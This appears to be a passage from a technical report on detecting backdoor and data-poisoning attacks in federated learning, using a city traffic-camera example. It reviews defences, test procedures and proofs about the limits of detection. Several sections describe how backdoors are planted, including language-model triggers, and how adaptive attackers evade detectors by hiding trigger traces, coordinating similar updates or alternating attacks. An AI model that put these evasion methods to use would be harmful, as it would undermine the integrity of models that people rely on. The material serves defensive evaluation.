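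In tests on a network of 12 devices with artificial data, the method recovered from a device that sent random noise or reversed its updates. The tests did not include backdoors, which can leave the average loss almost unchanged.

Any reference that drifts can miss a slow attack, so the city can guard against one by keeping an older, fixed model and having the voting cameras test it on the same images.

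### Tracing an attack through group totals

Rejecting a round does not identify the attacker, who can try again in the next one. Assumpcao and Villas give each device a reputation that affects its chance of selection. The server multiplies every participant's reputation by 0.85 after a rejected round and by 1.2 after an accepted one, up to a maximum of 1. An honest device that shared a round with an attacker soon recovers, while a device that spoils every round loses its influence. But because 0.85 times 1.2 is slightly more than 1, a device that alternates between bad and good rounds keeps returning to full reputation.

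Group testing, which laboratories use to find infected people by testing mixed samples, can identify attackers faster. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to devices by placing them in overlapping groups. Secure aggregation reveals only each group's total to the server. In the paper's small example, one group contains devices 1, 2 and 4, and the other contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's model looks poisoned, devices 2, 3 and 5 are clean, and device 1, device 4 or both must be attackers. The actual method uses probabilities because a group's test can be wrong.

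Xhemrishi and colleagues placed 15 devices in eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 validation examples, sorted the groups into clusters, and treated the cluster with the best results as clean. This assumes that at least one group has no attackers and that poisoning lowers validation results. The attacks they tested relabel data, which usually does lower those results, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger might not.

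The server can also learn more from overlapping groups than from a single total. If one group contained cameras A, B and C and another contained A, B, C and D, the server could get D's update by subtracting the first total from the second. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that their scheme gives the same privacy as secure aggregation over $r$ devices, where $r$ is the smallest number of devices whose updates the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group totals. In the five-device example, $r$ is 3.

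### Training several models in parallel

If the earlier models may be poisoned, the server could instead compare models trained at the same time. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) proposes Multi-Model Rotation, in which the server starts with several copies of a small language model. In each round, it sends each copy to a different random group of devices, though the groups may overlap. It combines each group's updates separately, then compares the models' parameters and their losses on a shared set of prompts. If one model differs unusually from the others, the server treats the devices that trained it as suspect and can restore an earlier version of the model.

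The comparison needs only the combined models, so it could work with secure aggregation. But the published procedure for finding the responsible devices also uses their individual updates.

Behfar and Mortier support the method with a theorem. Suppose a share $p$ of devices is hostile. Honest updates vary around a common average, and hostile updates vary around that average plus a bias $b$. Two copies of a model each average the updates of $n$ randomly chosen devices and take a step of size $\eta$. The expected squared distance between the two new models is

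$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta^1-\theta^2\rVert^2=\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2+p\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m+(1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h$ is the average squared distance of an honest update from the honest average, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m$ is the same for hostile updates. Without an attack, only $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h$ remains inside the brackets. The attack therefore changes the bracketed value by

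$$p\Big[(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h\Big]$$

The paper's introduction states that poisoning necessarily increases the expected distance, but this expression can be negative. The appendix does say that coordinated attackers who send similar updates can offset part of the increase, but they can more than offset it, as the table shows for $p=0.1$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h=10$.

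| Hostile updates | $\lVert b\rVert$ | $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m$ | Value in brackets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.00 | – |
| As varied as honest ones | 1 | 10 | 10.09 | +0.09 |
| Slightly less varied | 1 | 9.1 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Identical | 1 | 0 | 9.09 | −0.91 |
| Identical, with a large bias | 30 | 0 | 90.00 | +80.00 |

With a small bias, the attack raises the distance by less than 1 per cent even if hostile updates vary as much as honest ones. If they vary 9 per cent less, the increase disappears, and if they are identical to one another, the two models are closer together than they would be without an attack.

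Parallel models have this weakness because none of them is a clean reference. Every group comes from the same partly hostile population, so on average the attack moves all the models by the same amount, $p\,b$, and this shared shift cancels out when the server compares them. The attack then shows up only through chance differences in how many hostile devices each group contains. The comparison is most useful against a few devices with a very large bias, as in the last row. It is less useful with non-IID data, which increase $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h$.

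The experiments provide little evidence beyond this. Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 devices whose training text came from ten sentence openings, such as "Once upon a time,". Hostile devices added one of three trigger phrases. In the main backdoor test, with a fifth of devices available in each round, the method had a 75 to 90 per cent chance of ranking poisoned activity above clean activity, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a slow attack that added a small bias in every round, the chance was only 30 to 45 per cent, meaning that poisoned activity tended to look less suspicious than clean activity. Hostile updates that varied too little could explain this, but Behfar and Mortier do not investigate the cause.

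Some of the reported distances are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the distance between two models as

$$D_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2+\lVert\theta_j\rVert^2\right)}$$

which can never exceed 4. Yet the results include values of 16.9, 20.7 and 99.5, so they must come from a different measure. They also vary erratically. With three models, the slow attack produced the value of 99.5 in one run, while an attack that enlarged its updates produced only 0.038. Behfar and Mortier leave fully adaptive attackers to future work.

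### How long it takes to track one device

Where the server can see individual updates, it could instead follow each device over many rounds and look for a small but consistent bias. A second theorem by Behfar and Mortier shows why this is slow when devices take part only occasionally. If a device's updates have noise $\sigma$ in the direction of the attack, the number of updates needed to detect a bias $b$ is

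$$K\ \ge\ \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real attack, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5 per cent false positive rate and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 1.28. If the noise is twice the bias, the server needs $(1.96+1.28)^2\times 4$, or about 42, updates from the device.

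If the server picks 5 of the city's 500 cameras in each round, a camera takes part in 1 per cent of rounds and needs about 4,200 rounds to provide 42 updates. At one round an hour, that is 175 days. A stronger attack, with a bias as large as the noise, would take only about 11 updates, or 1,100 rounds, to detect.

The theorem also gives a bound for shorter periods. Over 1,000 rounds, each camera provides 10 updates on average, so the probability that a given camera provides fewer than 42 is at least $1-10/42$, or 76 per cent, though the true probability is almost 100 per cent.

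These calculations favour the defender because they assume that the server already knows the direction of the attack. Even so, they are a serious problem for any test that relies on a long record of each device, including FedMAST's drift test if devices rarely return. They do not show that parallel models work better, since Behfar and Mortier do not calculate how many rounds their own method needs.

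The server can shorten the wait by selecting the same cameras more often, or by pooling the records of cameras that share a supplier or software version. Pooling helps only if the attack affects the whole pool, because unaffected cameras would otherwise dilute the bias.

### A model that arrives finished

A buyer who receives a fine-tuned model has no training history to examine but may have the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses these to look for the trigger of a language model without running the suspect model:

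1. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation in the early layers.
3. Repeat the measurement between pairs of clean models, to find each token's normal mean and standard deviation.
4. Express the suspect's measurement for each token in standard deviations above that token's mean, and keep the highest value across the inspected layers.
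5. Report the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

If $\Delta W$ is the difference in one weight matrix and $x(k)$ is the representation of token $k$, the score for that matrix is

$$z(k)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,x(k)\rVert-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for clean pairs. The full method averages over related matrices before it standardises. This step is essential, because fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others. The raw rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

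The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt contained a trigger phrase, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating any of these triggers, but for six of the 14 backdoors, he chose which layers to inspect only after experiments that used the same triggers.

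The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for this purpose. This worked until the tests included two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Both scored 5 to 6 per cent above the threshold, so the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models.

The comparison had wrongly flagged a different training recipe as a backdoor. Khilar corrected this by rescaling every model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean model before comparing them. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that test. But six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a method that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the six.

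Adaptive attackers defeated the search for the trigger. When they kept the trigger's traces out of the inspected layers and disguised those layers, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. When they suppressed the measured signal during training, it recovered neither of two triggers, and the attack still succeeded every time. Some traces remained in individual layers, but other tokens had higher maximum scores. Other researchers have proved that some backdoors can remain hidden even from someone who has all the model's weights.

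The evidence also covers only small models, with at most half a billion parameters, and training data in which 12.5 per cent of examples carried the trigger. The method needs a finite list of possible triggers, such as a vocabulary, so it would not transfer easily to the city's classifier.

*BackFlush* tests a finished language model by its response to a new, harmless backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues found that models with one backdoor learn another more easily. They measure the suspect model's loss and a clean model's loss on examples with an artificial trigger, and flag the suspect if its loss is lower by more than a set amount. They criticise other defences for needing a clean model, but their test needs one too. The test might also flag a legitimate watermark, since owners can mark a model by teaching it a secret response to a secret phrase, which works like a backdoor.

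### Neighbours that compare what they find

In a network without a server, each device receives complete models from its neighbours and must judge them with its own data. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, present a method called ARGUS that lets devices check their suspicions with one another:

1. Each device searches a received model for a small pattern that makes it assign images to a particular class.
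2. If the device finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model.
3. It rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar pattern.
4. It stops accepting models from a sender after repeated rejections.

A model trained mostly on speed-limit signs may assign many images to that class without having a backdoor. Neighbours using different images will tend to find different patterns that produce this error, whereas they will tend to find versions of the same trigger if the model has a backdoor. Before training, the devices can set how similar the patterns must be to count as the same trigger by comparing randomly generated patterns, so they don't need an example of a real trigger.

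Biswas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 devices, two of them hostile. Each device had three neighbours, and the data were strongly non-IID ($\alpha=0.25$).

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 78.0% |
| Multi-Krum among neighbours | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| Rejecting exactly the hostile models | 48.4% | 0.1% |

When devices did not ask their neighbours for a second opinion, they rejected 82 per cent of the models they received. This stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with rejecting only the hostile models. Asking the neighbours reduced rejections to 14 per cent.

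The neighbours can lie, just as BaFFLe's voters can. If a device needs $\kappa$ matching reports, Biswas and colleagues assume that every device has at least $\kappa+1$ honest neighbours, so that enough remain after excluding the one that asks. $\kappa$ must also exceed the expected number of liars, so that they can't incriminate an honest device. If two reports were required, every device would need three honest neighbours, which is as many neighbours as each device has in the network they tested.

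ARGUS also gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides, because each device's neighbours see its complete model. It searches only for small patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign, so it does not cover semantic backdoors, such as one that responds to striped cars.

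## Setting the threshold and testing the screen

Every threshold trades missed poison against false alarms. Because poison is rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the city receives 100,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and its screen catches 95 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
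| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Kept | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 4.5 per cent of the flagged images are poisoned. If the city discards every flagged image, it loses 2 per cent of its clean data and keeps 5 poisoned images, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. If it asks inspectors to pick out the clean images and put them back, they may put back poisoned ones too. The professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' experiment missed over 86 per cent of clean-label poison. At that rate, inspectors would return more than 80 of the 95 flagged poisoned images to the training set.

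As the threshold gets stricter, the screen soon loses many clean images for each extra poisoned one it catches. If a stricter threshold raised the detection rate to 98 per cent and the false positive rate to 5 per cent, the city would catch 3 more poisoned images and lose 2,997 more clean ones.

### Repeated attempts

If the screen catches an attacker 95 per cent of the time, the attacker still has a 64 per cent chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of getting through at least once in 20 independent attempts. False alarms also accumulate. A test of the combined model that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of clean rounds discards about 50 of every 1,000 clean rounds, along with the work of every device that took part in them.

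Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker repeats the same attack, the screen may catch it every time or miss it every time.

If the city excluded a camera the first time the screen flagged it, the attacker would have a 5 per cent chance of getting an update through. But if the screen flags 5 per cent of honest updates, an honest camera has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged within 20 rounds. If the city instead waited for five flags in 20 rounds, it would exclude only about 0.3 per cent of honest cameras, or one or two in 500, but the attacker would have a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one update through before the fifth flag. The figures for honest cameras assume that false alarms fall on them at random, which they usually do not.

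### A threshold from clean data

Conformal anomaly detection turns scores into a threshold with a known false positive rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version, which the city could use as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ trusted images that played no part in training the models or choosing their settings.
2. Compute the score $s_i$ of each one.
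3. For an upload with score $s$, count the trusted images that score at least as high, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

4. Flag the upload if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate that the city is willing to accept.

With 99 trusted images and $\alpha$ at 2 per cent, the screen flags an upload if at most one trusted image scores at least as high. A clean upload has at most a 2 per cent chance of being flagged, whatever the scoring method, provided that clean uploads and the trusted images come from the same distribution. The screen has no such guarantee for poisoned images, and the share of them it catches depends on the scoring method.

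The smallest possible value of $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so the city needs at least 49 held-out images for a false positive rate of 2 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. With fewer, the rule never flags anything. The false positive rate is guaranteed only on average over possible trusted sets. With exactly 49 images and a 2 per cent target, the true rate has an 8 per cent chance of exceeding 5 per cent.

Poisoned images in the held-out set raise the threshold. With 99 held-out images and $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, an upload must score higher than all of them to be rejected, so a single high-scoring poisoned image can let similar poison through.

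The city may care more about the share of its flags that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. Given an acceptable share $\alpha$ of false flags, it sorts the $p$ values of all $m$ uploads, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ uploads with the smallest $p$ values. If a fifth of the flags may be false, a screen that catches 95 poisoned images among 100,000 can flag only about 24 clean ones. This requires $p$ values so small that the city would need about 4,200 held-out images to produce them. With 300, the procedure would normally flag nothing.

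### Separate thresholds for classes and devices

A single threshold can give an acceptable average while discarding most images of one kind of sign. Uneven class sizes make this worse. *RPP* reports tests on handwritten digits in which the largest class was between 2 and 200 times the size of the smallest. When the ratio rose from 2 to 100, the share of clean digits that the detector SCALE-UP wrongly flagged rose from 17.5 to 84.3 per cent. For a second detector, ASSET, that share rose from 38.0 to 52.7 per cent, while the share of poison it found fell from 88.1 to 33.3 per cent. At a ratio of 200, both detectors flagged almost nothing.

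The city can instead apply the conformal rule separately to each class, using only trusted images with that label. This limits false alarms in every class but requires more data. If 300 held-out images cover ten types of sign equally, each type has 30, and the lowest false positive rate the city can set is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. It could pool rare signs that look alike, or accept a higher false positive rate until it has taken more photographs.

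The same method works for camera models and sites. The city should take the camera model from its own records, because an attacker could otherwise claim to have the model with the loosest threshold. It should also set each camera's threshold from photographs the city has taken at the site, not from the camera's past uploads. If a camera has sent poisoned data from the start, a threshold based on its uploads would let that data through.

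### Who bears the false alarms

In Subramanian and colleagues' tests of FedMAST, five groups of honest data, each held by one device, provided 6.5 per cent of the honest updates but accounted for 33.2 per cent of the wrongful rejections. In one experiment, FedMAST rejected 83 per cent of the updates from the five worst-affected honest devices and 19 per cent of the others. These five devices did not have unusual label mixes. The most common class made up 43.3 per cent of their data on average, compared with 45.9 per cent across all devices. A city that looked only for cameras with an odd mix of signs might therefore fail to predict which cameras' updates the screen would reject.

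Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because it fell only from 95.74 per cent before the attack to 95.26 per cent in the last round. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the screen for each device.

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what a wrongly rejected participant can lose, including its reputation, future work and payments, and argues that developers should weigh these losses against the risk of missing an attacker. If a city always rejects the camera on a particular street, the residents get a classifier that has learned nothing from their street. *FUSE* (2026) shows how to report wrongful rejections. It proposes a screen for a form of federated learning that gives more weight to devices the model serves badly, and reports that the screen rejected between 0 and 9.7 per cent of honest updates from those devices.

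### Trust-based defences without the usual advantages

Tests of defences often give the defender advantages that a real one would not have. In October 2026, Tusar and Sazid re-examined defences that compare devices with a trusted reference, without those advantages. Earlier evaluations, including one of their own, had used test data to standardise the inputs, drawn the trusted set from the devices' data, relied on a single random seed or given the defence the attacker's exact trigger.

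They used three datasets of network traffic, in which a classifier has to distinguish several kinds of attack from benign traffic. Ten devices trained the classifier together, usually with two of them hostile and with non-IID data ($\alpha=0.3$). The hostile devices added a fixed amount, called the trigger's strength, to some of the measurements in a record and labelled the record "benign". The server had at least 1,024 trusted records, none of them from the devices. The researchers repeated each test with six random seeds.

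They compared plain averaging and FLTrust, which weights updates by their agreement with the server's own, with a new method called RepGuard. In each round, RepGuard trains a reference model $\theta_0$ on the trusted set and gives each device's model $\theta_i$ the score

$$s_i=w_r\cos(\bar\phi_i,\bar\phi_0)+w_\ell\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_0)+w_a\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_i)$$

The first term compares the two models' average internal features for each class of trusted records. The second compares their outputs on those records, and the third is the device model's accuracy on them. The weights on the three terms add up to 1. If at most $f$ of the $N$ devices are assumed to be hostile, RepGuard keeps the $N-2f$ highest-scoring updates, averages them with more weight on higher scores, and mixes in the server's own update.

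The table gives attack success rates as percentages on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset tested most thoroughly. The tests of data differences and hostile devices used a trigger strength of 1.

| What varied | Value | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strength | 0.5 | 40 | 23 | 10 |
| | 2 or more | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Data differences | $\alpha=0.1$ (largest) | 100 | 86 | 48 |
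| | $\alpha=0.3$ | 92 | 99 | 64 |
| | $\alpha=1$ | 98 | 98 | 58 |
| | $\alpha=10$ (smallest) | 98 | 98 | 94 |
| Hostile devices | 1 of 10 | 84 | 67 | 49 |
| | 2 of 10 | 94 | 98 | 68 |
| | 3 of 10 | 99 | 100 | 75 |
| | 4 of 10 | 99 | 100 | 64 |

Both defences helped against a weak trigger but failed against a strong one. In a longer and harsher test with a trigger strength of 5, the attack succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time with or without a defence. A defence can still make a model much more useful without removing its backdoor, as RepGuard did in this test by improving ordinary classification. Its macro-F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections and is averaged over all classes, was 0.683, compared with 0.626 for FLTrust and 0.296 for plain averaging.

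RepGuard's advantage was largest where devices' data differed most and almost vanished where their data were nearly alike. This is surprising, since hostile devices should be easier to identify when honest ones agree. Tusar and Sazid attribute its success with dissimilar devices to the server's own update and the comparison of features, but that does not explain its failure in what should be the easier case.

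RepGuard also discards honest updates by design. If the server expects two attackers, it keeps only six of ten updates, so it rejects updates from at least two of the eight honest devices in every round. If it expects four, it keeps only two.

An attacker who knew about RepGuard gained nothing by trying to evade it. The attacker trained the backdoor with a penalty for changing the model's internal features on clean data, and succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent for the ordinary attack. Varying the penalty's strength by a factor of 40 made little difference. Tusar and Sazid explain that imitating honest features conflicts with planting a backdoor. Consistent with that explanation, the attack also became slightly less successful against plain averaging, which has no screen to evade. However, a stronger trigger would have defeated RepGuard without any imitation, if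 the attacker could produce it in real traffic.

Giving the defender the trigger made a much larger difference. The server added the trigger to trusted records and lowered the score of any device whose model then classified them as benign. The attack success rate fell from 49 to 12 per cent, with no loss of classification quality. Tusar and Sazid conclude that earlier defences of this kind achieved near-zero attack success rates because the defender knew the trigger. When the defender did not know it, the most useful component was the server's own update, since removing that update raised the success rate to 71 per cent.

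On the dataset NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the defences did help against a trigger of strength 5. The attack success rate was 99.9 per cent with plain averaging, 58.6 per cent with FLTrust, 57.0 per cent with RepGuard and 40.0 per cent with an extended version of RepGuard. The difference between FLTrust and the extended version could be due to chance ($p=0.20$). The classifiers were also poor. Benign traffic made up 96 per cent of the data, and averaged across the ten classes, the best classifier recognised only 28 per cent of a class's records. On the third dataset, NF-ToN-IoT, the attack succeeded almost every time against all the defences but only 33 per cent of the time with plain averaging. Tusar and Sazid attribute the lower rate to the undefended classifier being too weak to learn the backdoor.

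They also tested differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise, so that the model reveals little about any one record. A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 16.5 to 0.32 lowered macro-F1 only from 0.654 to 0.623. The backdoor still worked 73 per cent of the time, down from 90, so strong privacy was not a defence in this setting.

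The results varied considerably between seeds and between experiments. At a trigger strength of 1 and with $\alpha=0.3$, the ordinary attack succeeded against RepGuard 40, 49 and 64 per cent of the time in three experiments, though the number of attackers may have differed. In an early trial with three seeds, RepGuard appeared to have a large and significant advantage on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but the advantage disappeared with six seeds.

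### Rankings that depend on who takes part

The choice of attack schedule can reverse the ranking of defences. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many attacks and defences with the same code and settings. In its main test on CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 devices were hostile, the server picked 10 devices at random in each round, and hostile devices attacked whenever they were picked. For comparison, it also tested a schedule used in many earlier studies, in which all the hostile devices send enlarged updates in a single round.

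The table shows results, in per cent, for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The averages cover the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the peak is the highest value in any round. The last column gives clean accuracy after training from scratch without an attack, apparently also on CIFAR-10. Of the two methods not described earlier, FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble one another, and the robust learning rate reverses changes to parameters on which too few devices agree.

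| Defence | Random participation, average | Random participation, peak | Single round, average | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 70.5 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 10.2 |
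| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

Trimmed mean stopped the single-round attack but did worse than no defence under random participation. Krum did better than no defence under random participation but failed to stop the single-round attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates in a single round resemble one another, so Krum treats them as the majority. Both averages for the robust learning rate look good, but the backdoor worked perfectly in at least one round, and a model trained with this defence from the start was nearly useless.

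The ranking of defences also changed with the dataset. DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models for signs of a backdoor, caught 10.4 per cent of hostile updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7 per cent on handwritten characters. Multi-Krum caught 83.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 26.3 per cent on handwritten characters.

In rounds without attackers, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1 per cent of honest updates, whereas Li and Dai had reported 15.0 to 41.4 per cent. FLAME rejected 39.3 per cent. Multi-Krum rejected none, but only because the researchers gave it the number of attackers in each round. A real server configured for one attacker per round would reject one honest device in every clean round.

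*BackFed* assumes that the server has no clean data, so it does not test FLTrust or any other method that uses a trusted set. Its attackers also control 10 per cent of all devices, far above the upper limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for phones.

Some published attacks are weaker than they look. Dao and colleagues found that the code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image can have. When they corrected this, the attack became much less effective. A later version of *BackFed* adds that most attacks need so much extra training time that a deadline set by the server could hinder them.

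### A test procedure

Surveys show how often published tests leave out the hard cases. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker and that most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 federated defences. About 40 per cent of the papers used only simple attacks, and just 24 per cent tested large populations of devices of which a few take part in each round. The city can avoid these gaps with the following procedure:

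1. **Separate the data.** Use different images for training, for the trusted set, for setting the threshold and for the final test. Keep all images from one camera and day together, since near-identical frames in two sets would make the screen look better than it is. Choose every setting before opening the final test set.
2. **Check the attack.** Run it without a defence and measure its success. Then show the same triggered images to an honestly trained model. In *BackFed*, one computed trigger fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time before any poisoning had begun, so a screen for poisoned updates could not have prevented those errors.
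3. **Run the screen on clean data alone.** Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, complain that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, which leaves false positives unreported. The damage can be severe. In Abad and colleagues' tests on clean data with 100 classes, models trained with Meta-Sift had an average accuracy of 12.6 per cent.
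4. **Keep the trigger secret.** Have one team build the attacks and another set up the screen. The second team should not know the trigger, the target class or the number of hostile cameras. Include at least one clean-label attack and one semantic backdoor.
5. **Vary the strength of the attack.** Change the visibility of the trigger, the number of poisoned images, the number of hostile cameras and the differences between cameras, one at a time. Include weak attacks, because Abad and colleagues found that a defence can fail against a simple attack even if it withstands harder ones.
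6. **Use realistic participation.** Select cameras at random, as the real system will, and also test a burst in which all the hostile cameras attack at once. Khan and colleagues point out that methods that need a continuous history of each device do not suit systems in which devices take part only occasionally.
7. **Let the attacker adapt.** Give the attacking team the screen's design and time to tune an attack against it. Allow simple changes too, such as a larger sticker.
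8. **Repeat everything with at least six seeds.** Six is the smallest number for which the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common way to compare two methods on the same seeds, can give a two-sided $p$ value below 0.05. In ten repeated runs by Abad and colleagues, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half the defences.
9. **Report what the screen discards.** Give the share of clean data lost for each class, camera model and site, and name the worst-affected cameras. Only 4 per cent of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed measured results for individual devices. Report the computing time as well.

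### What counts as failure

The city should decide what would make it reject the screen before it sees any results. The right limits depend on the harm a misread sign can do, but for the traffic-sign classifier they might be these:

- In the clean-only runs, average accuracy falls by more than one percentage point, or the screen discards more than 5 per cent of the clean images from any class or camera model.
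- In any seed, and in any round whose model the city might deploy, the attack success rate is more than five points above an honest model's error rate on the same triggered images.
- The screen meets these limits only when it knows the trigger, the target class or the number of attackers.

The second limit applies to the worst seed because averages can hide complete failures. RepGuard's average of 49 per cent had a standard deviation of 28 points across seeds, so the backdoor must have worked much more often in some runs than in others.

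If an attack fails without any defence, testing a screen against it does not show whether the screen works. Khan and colleagues simulated word prediction with 342,477 users, 50 of them in each round. Their attack had no effect even on plain averaging, so any screen would have passed that test.

Catching a few test attacks is weak evidence that the screen works. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of attacks of a given kind, the city would have to run 59 independent attacks and catch them all. If the screen misses one, the city would need 93 attacks in total to support the same claim.

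## What can be proved about detecting a backdoor

A screen that catches every test attack may still miss one that the testers did not think of. A proof can cover untried attacks, but only those that satisfy its premises.

### Four detectors

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a choice between two explanations for a dataset of $N$ samples, each an image with its label. Either every sample comes from a clean distribution $P_0$, or each has a probability $\gamma$ of coming from a poisoned distribution $P_b$ instead. The samples are independent, and the owner trains on them in a standard way. Both explanations are equally likely at the outset, so a detector that guesses is wrong half the time. A detector's error rate $R$ weights missed attacks and false alarms equally.

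They distinguish four types of detector by the information available to each.

| Type | Information available | Who is in this position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples | The buyer of a finished model |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples | An edge server that receives uploads |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution | Nobody in practice |
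| 3 | The training data and the exact clean and poisoned distributions | Nobody in practice |

A detector lower in the table can do anything that one higher up can do, so a limit on type 3 applies to all four. That limit is

$$R \ \ge\ \frac12-\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N,P_1^N)\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

where $P_1=\gamma P_b+(1-\gamma)P_0$ is the mixture of poisoned and clean samples, and the superscript $N$ means a whole dataset of $N$ samples. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 30 per cent of clean images and 31 per cent of poisoned ones contain something red, the distance is at least 0.01. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

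Suppose the city has 50,000 images, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and the distance between poisoned and clean images is 0.001. Then

$$R \ \ge\ 0.5-\frac{0.001\times 50{,}000}{2}\times 0.001 = 0.475$$

Even a detector given both distributions exactly would be wrong at least 47.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. At a distance of 0.02 or more, the bound falls to zero and rules nothing out. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" almost never occurs in clean data, so its distance from clean data is close to 1.

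A small distance also limits the attacker. The trained model depends on the attack only through the data, so poisoning cannot change the probability of any training result by more than the distance between the two datasets. In the example, that distance is at most 0.05, so the attack can raise the chance of a working backdoor by at most five percentage points. An attack that raised it from 5 to 95 per cent would need a distance of at least 0.9. A type 3 detector would then be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, since it could train a model and test the trigger on it. The city's main obstacle is therefore that it doesn't know the trigger.

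The bound does not use information about which camera sent each image. If all the poison comes from one camera, that information may reveal more than the images alone.

### No detector for every attack

Pichler and colleagues then ask whether a single detector could work without knowing the attack. They require its error rate to be at most $\alpha$ for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. With $\beta=0.001$, the two distributions barely overlap, so detection should be easy.

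Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that it does not. If there are infinitely many possible samples, no type 2 detector can guarantee an error rate below one half. If the number of possible samples is a finite $|\mathcal X|$, the detector needs a dataset of at least

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

samples. For an error rate of 10 per cent with $\beta=0.001$, this comes to about 60 samples for a small table of flower measurements, but to more than $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10 and more than $10^{369{,}000}$ for a set of US traffic signs.

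More trusted images would not help, and their number does not appear in the formula. A type 2 detector already has the exact clean distribution, which gives it more information than any number of clean samples could.

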